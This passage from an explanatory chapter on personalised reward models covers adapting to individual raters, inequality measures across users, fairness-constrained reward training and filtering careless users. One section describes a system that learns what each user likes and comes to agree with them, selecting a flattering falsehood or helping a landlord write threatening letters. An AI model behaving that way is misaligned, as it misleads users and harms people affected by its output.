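
An ordinary reward model, which scores each response the same for every user, was right 62.6% of the time. A user who had made only five comparisons would have been better off with the ordinary model. Many combinations of 13 likes and dislikes can explain five choices, so the fitted weights may be the wrong combination.

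Recording who made each comparison mattered a great deal. When the researchers fitted new users' weights to the features of the ordinary model, which had learned from pooled choices, accuracy after ten comparisons was 62.9%, almost the same as without adaptation. They also gave ten of a user's past choices to two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which did no better than chance. Those models may have applied their own standard for a good answer, which has little to do with adverbs.

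The theory in the paper favours many raters over many comparisons per rater. With $m$ raters who make $n$ comparisons each, the gap between a model's loss on the training data and its loss on the whole population is limited roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{v_{\text{within}}}{n}+v_{\text{between}}\right)},$$

where $v_{\text{within}}$ is how much the loss varies among one person's comparisons and $v_{\text{between}}$ is how much the average loss varies from person to person. Suppose these are 0.2 and 0.05. If 1,000 raters make 60 comparisons each, the expression comes to 0.0073. If 6,000 raters make ten each, it comes to 0.0034, less than half as much for the same number of labels. Taken to its end, the formula favours one comparison per rater. But a single comparison leaves that rater's own weights almost undetermined, so a developer that wants to learn features should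 probably stop well short of that.

Park and colleagues analyse the same two-stage procedure and find that the limit on a newcomer's error has two parts. The first comes from imperfect features and shrinks as anyone contributes more data. The second is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of comparisons the newcomer has made, so a larger original pool does not reduce it. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes a network that estimates the weights in one pass from a small set of the newcomer's choices, which saves computing but still requires those choices.

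### Weaker results with real raters

Invented people with 13 firm tastes are easier to tell apart than real ones. Barreto and colleagues came closer to real people by replacing raters with eight or ten published reward models, which developers had trained on human choices. They trained on all but one of these reward models, then used 50 comparisons to adapt to the one left out. In most cases, their method matched or clearly outperformed the ordinary model. However, they had removed every example on which two or fewer of the reward models disagreed with the majority, so the test concentrated on cases where adaptation could help most.

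Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, used people's own choices from PRISM and Community Alignment. They split each person's weights into a part that everybody shares and a personal deviation from it:

$$w_u=\bar w+\delta_u.$$

A penalty keeps the deviation small unless the data support it, and setting it to zero shows how much the personal part contributes.

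On Community Alignment, with 200 people who typically supplied 225 comparisons each, the full model was right about 67% of the time, 3 points better than the reward model it started from. Removing every personal deviation changed its accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. The researchers also fitted the shared part on 140 people and adapted it to the other 60, using between 5 and 50 comparisons from each. Adaptation never beat the shared default, and with five comparisons it was 1.2 points worse. Personal weights gave no reliable gain on PRISM either, though PRISM has much less data per person. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) counts 1,287 PRISM participants with at least six conversations, and they average six each.

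The method can find personal tastes when they are strong. With invented users who often wanted opposite things, a user's own weights predicted 91% of choices, while one shared set predicted 52%. When the researchers planted an artificial preference in PRISM's data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. A lack of data therefore doesn't fully explain the poor results with real preferences.

One possible explanation is that the researchers used an existing reward model, unchanged, to turn responses into numbers. If that model was trained on pooled choices, it may have lost the qualities on which people differ, as the ordinary model did in the test by Barreto and colleagues. People's tastes may also change with the topic, so that no fixed set of weights describes them. Eldagla and colleagues accept that they could have missed weaker or differently encoded preferences. Even so, a developer shouldn't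 count on a few comparisons to help users whom its default model suits badly. Some earlier results were more encouraging, but Eldagla and colleagues report, from correspondence with the developers of a similar method, LoRe, that a bug in preparing the data had affected its published accuracies.

### What newcomers inherit from the first raters

Adaptation makes a developer less dependent on recruiting raters who match its users. When Barreto and colleagues drew raters and new users from populations with different tastes, the adaptive and ordinary models both got worse, but the ordinary one got much worse.

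The features still come from the original pool of raters. Suppose these raters all like accuracy and detail in the same proportion and disagree only about bluntness. The model can then explain all their choices with one feature for bluntness and another that combines accuracy and detail. A new user wants answers that are accurate but short. A positive weight on the combined feature gives him long answers, and a negative weight gives him inaccurate ones. However many comparisons he makes, no weights will give him what he wants, because the raters never disagreed about how much accuracy matters relative to detail.

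Park and colleagues prove a guarantee for newcomers, but it assumes that the original raters' weights vary in every direction the features can represent. A pool without wheelchair users can fail this requirement on travel advice, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply. If no rater's choice depended on whether a route had steps, training was unlikely to produce a feature for steps, and the model may learn nothing from a wheelchair user who picks the step-free route thirty times.

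Newcomers also get a default, because the system has to answer their first question before it knows anything about them. Someone who uses it once gets only the default. The developer could give users of unknown type a single merged policy, but would still have to choose that policy. If the default drives some people away, as in the Swahili example, the system adapts only to those who stay.

### Who is easiest to predict

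Adapting to individuals should help people with unusual tastes most, since a shared default already suits everyone else. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, found that these people's ratings are harder to predict. The researchers ran 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets of people's ratings of texts, for instance for politeness or hate speech. Each algorithm predicted individuals' ratings from the rest of the data, and the researchers compared its errors for different people within the same dataset.

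Errors were larger for people who disagreed more with others. For each standard deviation of extra disagreement, the squared error rose by 0.025 (95% interval 0.016 to 0.033), measured as a share of the squared range of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, that adds 250 to the squared error. If an algorithm is typically about 20 points off for an average person, it would be about 25 points off for someone whose disagreement with others is one standard deviation higher.

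Predictions were not significantly more accurate for people who had rated more texts ($p=0.158$). One plausible reason is that an algorithm can predict the ratings of someone with ordinary views from everybody else's ratings, so it gains little from more of that person's own.

The evidence is correlational. The researchers didn't remove anyone's ratings and retrain the algorithms, so the result doesn't show that a person could supply less data without losing accuracy. Barreto and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily as each user supplied more data, but their users were invented. Careless ratings, which no algorithm could predict, may also explain part of the link with disagreement. A few of the 15 algorithms predict little more than an average, so they will do badly for dissenters, but leaving out any one of the six families of algorithms didn't substantially change the result.

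Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset builders who want accurate models should write guidelines that bring raters into closer agreement. Such guidelines suit raters in the extension role, but if raters are supplying evidence about communities' views, the guidelines would remove the differences the developer hoped to learn.

### Limits that a user's weights can't set

A system that learns what each user likes may also learn to agree with them. Barreto and colleagues warn that adaptation could reinforce people's existing views and create echo chambers. They also hope adaptation will give people with minority views answers that reflect their perspective.

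They see the language model as a safeguard. If it writes only accurate, ethical answers, choosing among them by a user's weights mostly affects things like style. That condition is hard to meet when the system chooses from many answers, and in their tests it chose from up to 40. If 1% of answers contain a falsehood that a user would welcome, at least one of 40 independent answers contains it about 33% of the time, and the system may well select that answer when it applies the user's weights. The safeguard is also weaker if the developer uses the weights to change the language model instead of only to rank its answers.

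Adaptation also leaves out the judgements of people who are affected by the system but don't use it. For example, a landlord who compares draft eviction letters may teach the system that he likes threatening ones, while the tenant makes no comparisons.

A developer can limit adaptation with features whose weights users cannot change. Barreto and colleagues note that it should be easy to add features for agreed measures such as safety and factual accuracy. Suppose a false but flattering answer scores 1.5 points higher than an accurate one with a user's own weights. The accurate answer then wins only if the fixed penalty for falsehood exceeds 1.5 points. Somebody has to decide what counts as false or threatening and how large each penalty should be. Barreto and colleagues recommend rules for data collection that separate real disagreement from the denial of facts, but whoever writes those rules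 faces the same decision. The developer has fewer questions to settle in advance, but people are likely to disagree most strongly about those that remain.

### The participatory ceiling

Personal weights can show that a patient likes plain language, but they can't determine whether a clinic should record its consultations at all. Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* that the people affected should share in such decisions, and that a general-purpose model is the wrong place to make most of them.

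One review of attempts to involve the public in AI models sorted them by how much power participants gained. At the lowest level, consultation, developers ask for people's preferences. Inclusion lets people discuss particular design choices, collaboration lets them help create the options, and ownership lets them shape the whole process. Ordinary RLHF is consultation in every respect, because raters choose between outputs and have no say over the model's purpose, its other data or its release. Collective Constitutional AI went somewhat further in whom it involved and what it asked them, but participants couldn't decide how their input would change the model.

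Suresh and colleagues call this limit the "participatory ceiling" and give two reasons for it. First, companies control most of these models and have little incentive to share that control, especially when they aren't legally liable for how customers use them. Second, participation depends on local knowledge, but a general model is meant to work everywhere, so its uses and stakeholders are open-ended. Participants have to judge abstractions. A teacher can describe the risks of an AI tutor in her own classroom, but she would find it harder to say whether "being respectful" matters more than "conveying clear intentions" for every possible use.

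The second reason would still apply if a university, a government or an open-source project built the model. The first is easier to change, since a company could in principle bind itself to follow a panel. The ceiling also allows some influence, since Anthropic did adopt the disability principle. Suresh and colleagues want developers to keep consulting people about the general model, but think this isn't enough by itself.

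### A middle layer for clinics

They propose two layers on top of the general model, or foundation. The middle layer, which they call the subfloor, holds shared data, adapted models, tests and rules for one domain, such as clinical care or finance. Charities, local governments, unions or advocacy groups would own it. The surface layer is a particular tool used in a particular place. Specifying the tool's use makes it possible to identify the people concerned, much as in the EU's rules for high-risk systems.

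One of their cases is a tool that listens to a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the doctor's notes. It has to cope with many accents and dialects, because a misheard symptom could end up in a medical record. The work would go roughly as follows:

- A patient organisation in a mostly Black community collects speech in African American Language. It identifies maternal health as a particular risk, and Black midwives help to specify which errors to look for.
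- An organisation for Asian-American immigrants collects speech in its community's accents and identifies mental health as a risk.
- The organisations pool their recordings, fine-tune one shared speech model and test it for both sets of errors.
- Patients and staff at each hospital study the results and decide whether they want the tool. If they do, they add tests for local needs and a way for patients to opt out.

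The midwives supply evidence, and the hospital's patients and staff have authority over a question narrow enough for them to settle.

Pooling matters because a single clinic sees too few people from a small community to measure the tool's error rate for them precisely. Suppose 60 of a clinic's 3,000 patients speak a certain dialect, and the tool makes a serious error in 10% of their consultations. With one recording from each of them, the clinic can measure the error rate to within about 8 percentage points. Fifty such clinics, with 3,000 speakers in total, can measure it to within about 1 point.

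In finance, where banks keep their fraud-detection systems secret, the middle layer would rely more on complaints. Cardholders would report wrongly declined payments to a hotline, volunteers from groups at high risk would make test purchases, and a working group would look for patterns and issue guidance to banks. The working group could belong to a body that banks already follow, such as the council that sets security standards for payment cards.

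Suresh and colleagues discussed each case with an expert in the field, but the cases are hypothetical, so they don't show that organisations would cooperate or that patients would be better served. The closest example in their review was UbuntuAI, an exploratory project in which African artists would jointly build a dataset of their work, license it and be paid. They also point to existing organisations in clinical care, including the Patient-Led Research Collaborative.

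### What local control costs

A domain layer starts from a model somebody else trained. Fine-tuning on new recordings can teach it a dialect, but Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that an adapted model inherits the original's limitations, including its biases. If raters elsewhere trained the general model to write confident summaries, the adapted model may draft a confident note from an uncertain conversation in any dialect. The patient organisations would have to notice this and either pay to correct it or persuade the developer to correct it. Suresh and colleagues hope organisations acting together will be harder for a developer to ignore. In their journalism case, publishers and writers bargain jointly over the use of their work as training data.

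Small communities face the highest cost per person. At the pay and speed used in earlier examples, 20,000 comparisons cost about $9,300, excluding engineers, tests and meetings. That is less than half a cent per person in a community of two million, but $4.67 in one of 2,000. The work also takes time from people who may have little to spare. Sharing a layer spreads the cost, but the communities then have to agree on whose errors matter most and how to divide the data collection. Suresh and colleagues warn that a very broad layer, such as one for all English speakers, could become as centralised as the general model. A powerful company could also use any layer to make its own decisions look like the public's.

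Responsibility also becomes harder to trace. If the tool leaves a drug allergy out of a patient's notes, the fault may lie with the general model, the shared speech model or the hospital's checks. Suresh and colleagues compare the developer to a company that runs an app store and can set conditions for the apps it hosts, but they leave open who should be liable.

Many conversations with a chatbot also don't belong to any domain. Someone who writes to it about a death in the family isn't using a hospital's or a bank's system, and no organisation of patients or customers has adapted the model for them, so they get the developer's default.

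## Checking who is badly served and revising the data

Once people are using a system, its developer can find out whom the default suits badly. The developer can compare how well the reward model predicts different people's choices, see who stops using the system, and take complaints from people affected by it. It can then buy new ratings to correct some of the guesses it made when it first recruited raters.

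### Measuring inequality between users

Suppose a reward model correctly predicts 90% of the choices of two users, and 80%, 60% and 50% of the choices of three others. The average, 74%, doesn't show that the model predicts the fifth user's choices no better than a coin toss. *From Efficiency to Equity* (Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues, 2025) measures the spread across users with formulas that economists use for income inequality. In the table, $x_u$ is the model's accuracy or error rate for user $u$, $\bar x$ is the average and $n$ is the number of users. The last two columns give the results for these five users.

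| Measure | Formula | Using accuracy | Using error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap | $\max_u x_u-\min_u x_u$ | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Standard deviation | $\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_u (x_u-\bar x)^2}$ | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Gini coefficient | $\frac{1}{2n^2\bar x}\sum_{u,v}\lvert x_u-x_v\rvert$ | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Generalised entropy (one version) | $-\frac1n\sum_u \ln\frac{x_u}{\bar x}$ | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Atkinson index (extreme version) | $1-\frac{\min_u x_u}{\bar x}$ | 0.32 | 0.62 |
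| Kuznets ratio | total for the highest fifth ÷ total for the lowest fifth | 1.8 | 5 |

The Gini coefficient compares every user with every other. If each pair counts twice, the differences between the five accuracies add up to 4.4, so

$$G=\frac{4.4}{2\times 5^2\times 0.74}\approx 0.12.$$

A value of 0 means perfect equality. For the Kuznets ratio, equality is 1.

Inequality indices depend heavily on whether the developer calculates them from accuracy or error. If the model improved by 5 percentage points for all five users, the Gini coefficient would fall from 0.119 to 0.111 for accuracy but rise from 0.34 to 0.42 for error. The extreme Atkinson index depends on the lowest value, which belongs to the worst-served user if the developer enters accuracies and to the best-served user if it enters errors. A developer should therefore choose between accuracy and error before seeing the results,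 and report the worst-served users' accuracy alongside any index.

### Streets, jokes and pictures

Gowaikar and colleagues tried these measures on three tasks. In the first, 22 people, chosen to include under-represented groups, compared street views of Montreal on 35 criteria, such as how welcoming a place looked. The model agreed with them only 50–52% of the time. The gap between the people it predicted best and worst was 7 or 8 points, and the Gini coefficient was about 0.01. By that measure the model served people almost equally, but so would a model that guessed. Inequality was higher on the criteria the model predicted best. The researchers tried five ways of adjusting the data or the training, and none made a clear difference.

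The second task used 1,000 people with very different tastes who had each rated the same 100 jokes. The model gave each joke a single score for everybody. During training, its average error fell while the error for the worst-predicted person rose.

The researchers also compared ways of putting people's joke ratings on a common scale. With two simple methods, the average squared error was about 0.27, and the worst-predicted fifth of people had 4.8 times the error of the best-predicted fifth. Mehestan scaling, which rescales each person's scores based on everyone's rating habits, cut that ratio to 2.8 but raised the average error to 0.89. Even the best-predicted fifth must therefore have had an error of about 0.32 or more, higher than the average under the simple methods. Some of the increase may come from the change of scale, but a developer that looked only at the ratio could still choose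 a model that was worse for almost everyone.

The third task, choosing between AI-generated pictures, had a better outcome. Among people with more than 20 test comparisons, training a general image model on human choices raised accuracy from 51% to 65% and lowered the Gini coefficient from 0.11 to 0.08. The standard deviation in accuracy between people was still 18 points. Chance explains some of that, because with 20 comparisons each, people the model served equally well would still differ by about 11 points. Removing that noise leaves a real spread of at least 15 points.

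These measures work only if the dataset shows who made each choice. Gowaikar and colleagues name several widely used datasets that don't, including WebGPT and Safe RLHF.

### Limiting the gap during training

A developer that finds a gap between groups can try to limit it when it retrains the reward model. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, propose a method for this called FARO. For each group $i$, it calculates

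$$q_i=\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)\mid S=i\big],$$

the average probability that the reward model gives to the response the rater chose. $S$ is the group recorded for that comparison. The developer then picks one of three kinds of limit:

- demographic parity keeps each group's $q_i$ within a set distance of a reference group's;
- equalised odds does the same separately for comparisons that the model ranks correctly and those it ranks wrongly;
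- counterfactual fairness does it separately within each level of a characteristic that may properly matter, such as age in a teaching tool.

Training minimizes the usual loss plus a penalty for each broken limit, and raises the penalties on limits that stay broken. Comparing each group with a single reference group reduces the comparisons among twenty groups from 190 to 19, but two of the other groups can then differ from each other by up to twice the limit.

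Equalising $q_i$ can distort the model when one group is more divided than another. In the business-advice example, a model that correctly predicted how often A and B prefer the blunt reply (0.9 and 0.2) would have $q_A=0.82$ and $q_B=0.68$, a gap of 14 points. Training could reduce the gap to 5 points by making the model less accurate about A, or by lowering its prediction for B from 0.2 to 0.05, which raises $q_B$ to 0.77 but overstates how much B's members agree.

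FARO can't limit a gap between groups if nobody recorded who belongs to them, because every comparison needs a value of $S$. Its guarantee is also weaker when the smallest group has few comparisons. The part of the permitted error that comes from limited data is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of comparisons in that group, so it is ten times larger with 100 comparisons than with 10,000. Choi and colleagues suggest that a classifier or a language model could infer missing characteristics, but a question about wheelchair ramps doesn't show whether the person rating the answer uses a wheelchair.

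### The people who rate and the people described

Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM, using the raters' recorded groups, and tested how they treat people described in a text. One test, BBQ, uses questions that the text doesn't give enough information to answer, and measures how often a model answers with a stereotype. They tried three small language models with each of the three limits. The bias score fell in all nine cases, by 5% to 54%, while accuracy on these questions changed by −1.3 to +4.4 points.

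In a second test, the reward model picked the best of ten answers to prompts that mentioned social groups. This reduced toxicity by 54–81% for Google's Gemma, but by less than 10% for the other two models.

The BBQ comparison used the original language models as its baseline. It didn't include reward models trained on the same PRISM data without limits, so some of the improvement may have come from the data rather than the limits.

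Predicting groups of raters equally well is also a different goal from treating the people an answer mentions equally. Choi and colleagues give the example question "Who is better at maths, Alice, Bob, or unknown?" Suppose 70% of male raters and 70% of female raters choose Bob. A reward model could predict both groups' choices equally well and learn the stereotype from both. A model that always preferred "unknown" would treat Alice and Bob alike but would predict most raters' choices wrongly. A developer can apply FARO's limits to groups of raters or to groups of people mentioned in answers, but must decide which kind of group $S$ records and then test both kinds of fairness.

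### Learning from users' own choices

Users can supply new ratings as well as show where the old ones fall short. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) argues that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, which may be on subjects hired raters know little about. Users' choices also show the developer who its users are and what they ask, which it could only guess before release.

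Frequent users can dominate these data. If 100 people each make 30 choices a month and another 900 make one each, a tenth of the users supply 77% of the data. Stanford's textbook chapter suggests averaging each person's choices, then averaging across people. The result is noisier, because someone who made one choice counts as much as someone who made thirty.

Equal weights don't recover the judgements of people who have stopped using a system. Suppose 1,000 members of each of two groups try a chatbot, and six months later 800 members of A and 300 members of B still use it. Counting every remaining user equally gives B 27% of the weight. A developer that kept records of who signed up can restore B's share to half, but the 300 who stayed are probably the members who minded the chatbot's faults least. The records also leave out people who never tried the chatbot.

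### Careless users and unusual ones

Users also have no particular reason to choose carefully. A developer can't easily check them with gold labels or repeated comparisons, because they came for help with their own problems. Cai and Li suggest taking the two answers from different models, one of them stronger. Careful users should pick the stronger model's answer more often than not, while careless ones will pick it about half the time. If $\mu$ is how often careful people prefer the stronger model, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ picks it with probability

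$$\tfrac12+\eta\left(\mu-\tfrac12\right).$$

With $\mu=0.8$, a user who picks the stronger model's answer in 34 of 50 comparisons has an estimated attentiveness of $(0.68-0.5)/0.3=0.6$. Because 50 choices give a noisy estimate, Cai and Li also estimate how attentiveness varies across all users, using expectation-maximisation, the method behind EM-DPO. They combine this with each user's own choices to rank users by attentiveness, and keep the choices of those who rank highly.

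In the main tests, they simulated 400 users and discarded the 20% who seemed least attentive. A model trained with DPO on the remaining users' choices beat its starting version more often than a model trained on everyone's choices did. The difference was between 1 and 8 percentage points in eight settings. Filtering didn't help when both answers came from the same model, because careful and careless users looked alike.

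The method can mistake an unusual opinion for carelessness. Suppose a user reads every answer but prefers the weaker model's gentler style, and picks the stronger model only 15 times out of 50. Attentiveness can't go below zero, so the method ranks her among the most careless users. Yet someone choosing by coin toss would pick the stronger model 15 times or fewer only about 0.3% of the time. If 10% of users are careless and another 10% belong to a group that carefully picks each model half the time, discarding the lowest-ranked fifth would remove almost everyone in both groups.

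Cai and Li's tests couldn't reveal this problem, because every attentive user's preferences came from the same reward model. Cai and Li acknowledge that a fully attentive user with $\mu=0.6$ would make the same pattern of choices as a barely attentive one with $\mu=1$ and $\eta=0.2$. They suggest estimating $\mu$ separately for different groups, or using an existing reward model to estimate it for each user. The first requires knowing the groups, and the second means judging new users by the tastes of earlier raters.

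I would keep anyone who reliably prefers the weaker model, since careless choices wouldn't consistently favour it. Before excluding anyone else, the developer should check whether the filter removes many more people for some languages, countries or subjects than for others. It could also ask some of the people it plans to exclude to judge a few pairs again.

### When poor service reduces the data

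Stanford's chapter gives formulas for a loop like the one in the earlier Swahili example. In each round, the data from a group depend on how well the system served it in the round before, and the quality of service depends on the data. If one group starts out with service $R_0$ times as good as another's, then after $T$ rounds the ratio is

$$R_T=R_0^{\,k^T}.$$

The exponent $k$ measures how strongly an advantage in one round carries over to the next. With the chapter's value of $k=1.2$, a 10% lead grows to 27% after five rounds and 80% after ten. After fifteen, the better-served group's service is 4.3 times as good as the other group's. With $k=1$, the lead stays at 10%, and with $k=0.5$, it shrinks to 0.3% after five rounds.

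These numbers, including the chosen value of 1.2, are only illustrations. Elsewhere, the chapter reports that a simulated 10% lead grows to 30–40% over fifteen rounds, much less than its formula gives. Each addition of data usually helps less than the last, which pushes $k$ below 1. The gap can still keep widening if people are quick to leave. If quality grows with the square root of the data, the gap widens only when use rises faster than the square of quality.

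The chapter supports the loop only with a simulation, but a developer could measure both parts of it in its own product. To see how much a group's data improve the service the group gets, the developer can train models on a quarter, half and all of the group's ratings and compare how well they serve the group. To see how service affects use, it can give an improved model to a random half of the group and check after three months whether more of them still use the product than in the other half.

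### A procedure for revising the data

Before release, the developer should write down whom it expects to serve, what share of users it expects from each group, and whom it has left out. Stanford's chapter has a template for recording who benefits from a design decision, who loses and why the developer accepts that. After release, the developer can compare its expectations with its actual users. Suppose it hired 800 raters from A and 200 from B, expecting B to be 20% of users, and B turns out to be 60%. By the earlier formula, the 1,000 raters now give only the precision of 500. Hiring 250 more raters from B would restore the precision to that of 1,000.

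The developer should also hold some people's ratings back from training and test the model on them. Gowaikar and colleagues did this in the picture task, where the model was right 64% of the time for new people and 65% for people in its training data. Leaving out a whole group is a harder test. For example, a developer could train on nine countries' ratings, test on the tenth, and repeat this for each country. If accuracy is typically 6 points lower in the country left out, it may drop at least as much in a country the developer never recruited from. PRISM and Community Alignment record where raters live, so researchers could try this without hiring anyone.

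After release, the developer needs a panel drawn from the population it meant to serve, including people who stopped using the system and people who never used it. The panel's ratings have to stay out of training, or the model will learn to suit the panel and the ratings will no longer show how well it serves everyone else. Panel members should also say whether each answer is good enough to use, because comparing answers shows only which one they prefer.

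The developer should decide in advance which results will make it recruit again. Stanford's chapter gives two examples: one group being served twice as well as another, or accuracy for any group falling below a fixed minimum. If a developer checks 40 groups every month with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, it can expect chance to produce two false alarms a month. It could repeat the test on new people before spending money on recruitment.

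More ratings won't always help, so the developer should add a group's ratings in batches and keep recruiting only while accuracy rises. If accuracy stays flat, the developer can use repeated judgements to check whether the group's members disagree with each other, and ask them what was missing from the answers.

Finally, people who don't use the system need a way to complain about it. Stanford's chapter recommends a button for reporting unfairness, but a tenant who receives a threatening letter won't see that button and may not know that a chatbot wrote the letter. A form that needs no account would help, as would an arrangement with tenants' advisers, who see many such letters and may notice a pattern. The developer can investigate without reading the landlord's conversations by generating similar letters with its model and having tenants and advisers judge them.

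The number of complaints is a poor measure of harm, because people with time and confidence complain more. But a single complaint can reveal a group missing from the developer's list, and the developer can then add that group to its tests and its next round of recruitment.

Developers and researchers have tried only parts of this procedure. Gowaikar and colleagues measured accuracy for each person and tested a model on new people. OpenAI announced changes to its Model Spec after consulting the public. Stanford's chapter recommends written records, triggers and complaint channels but reports no trials of them.
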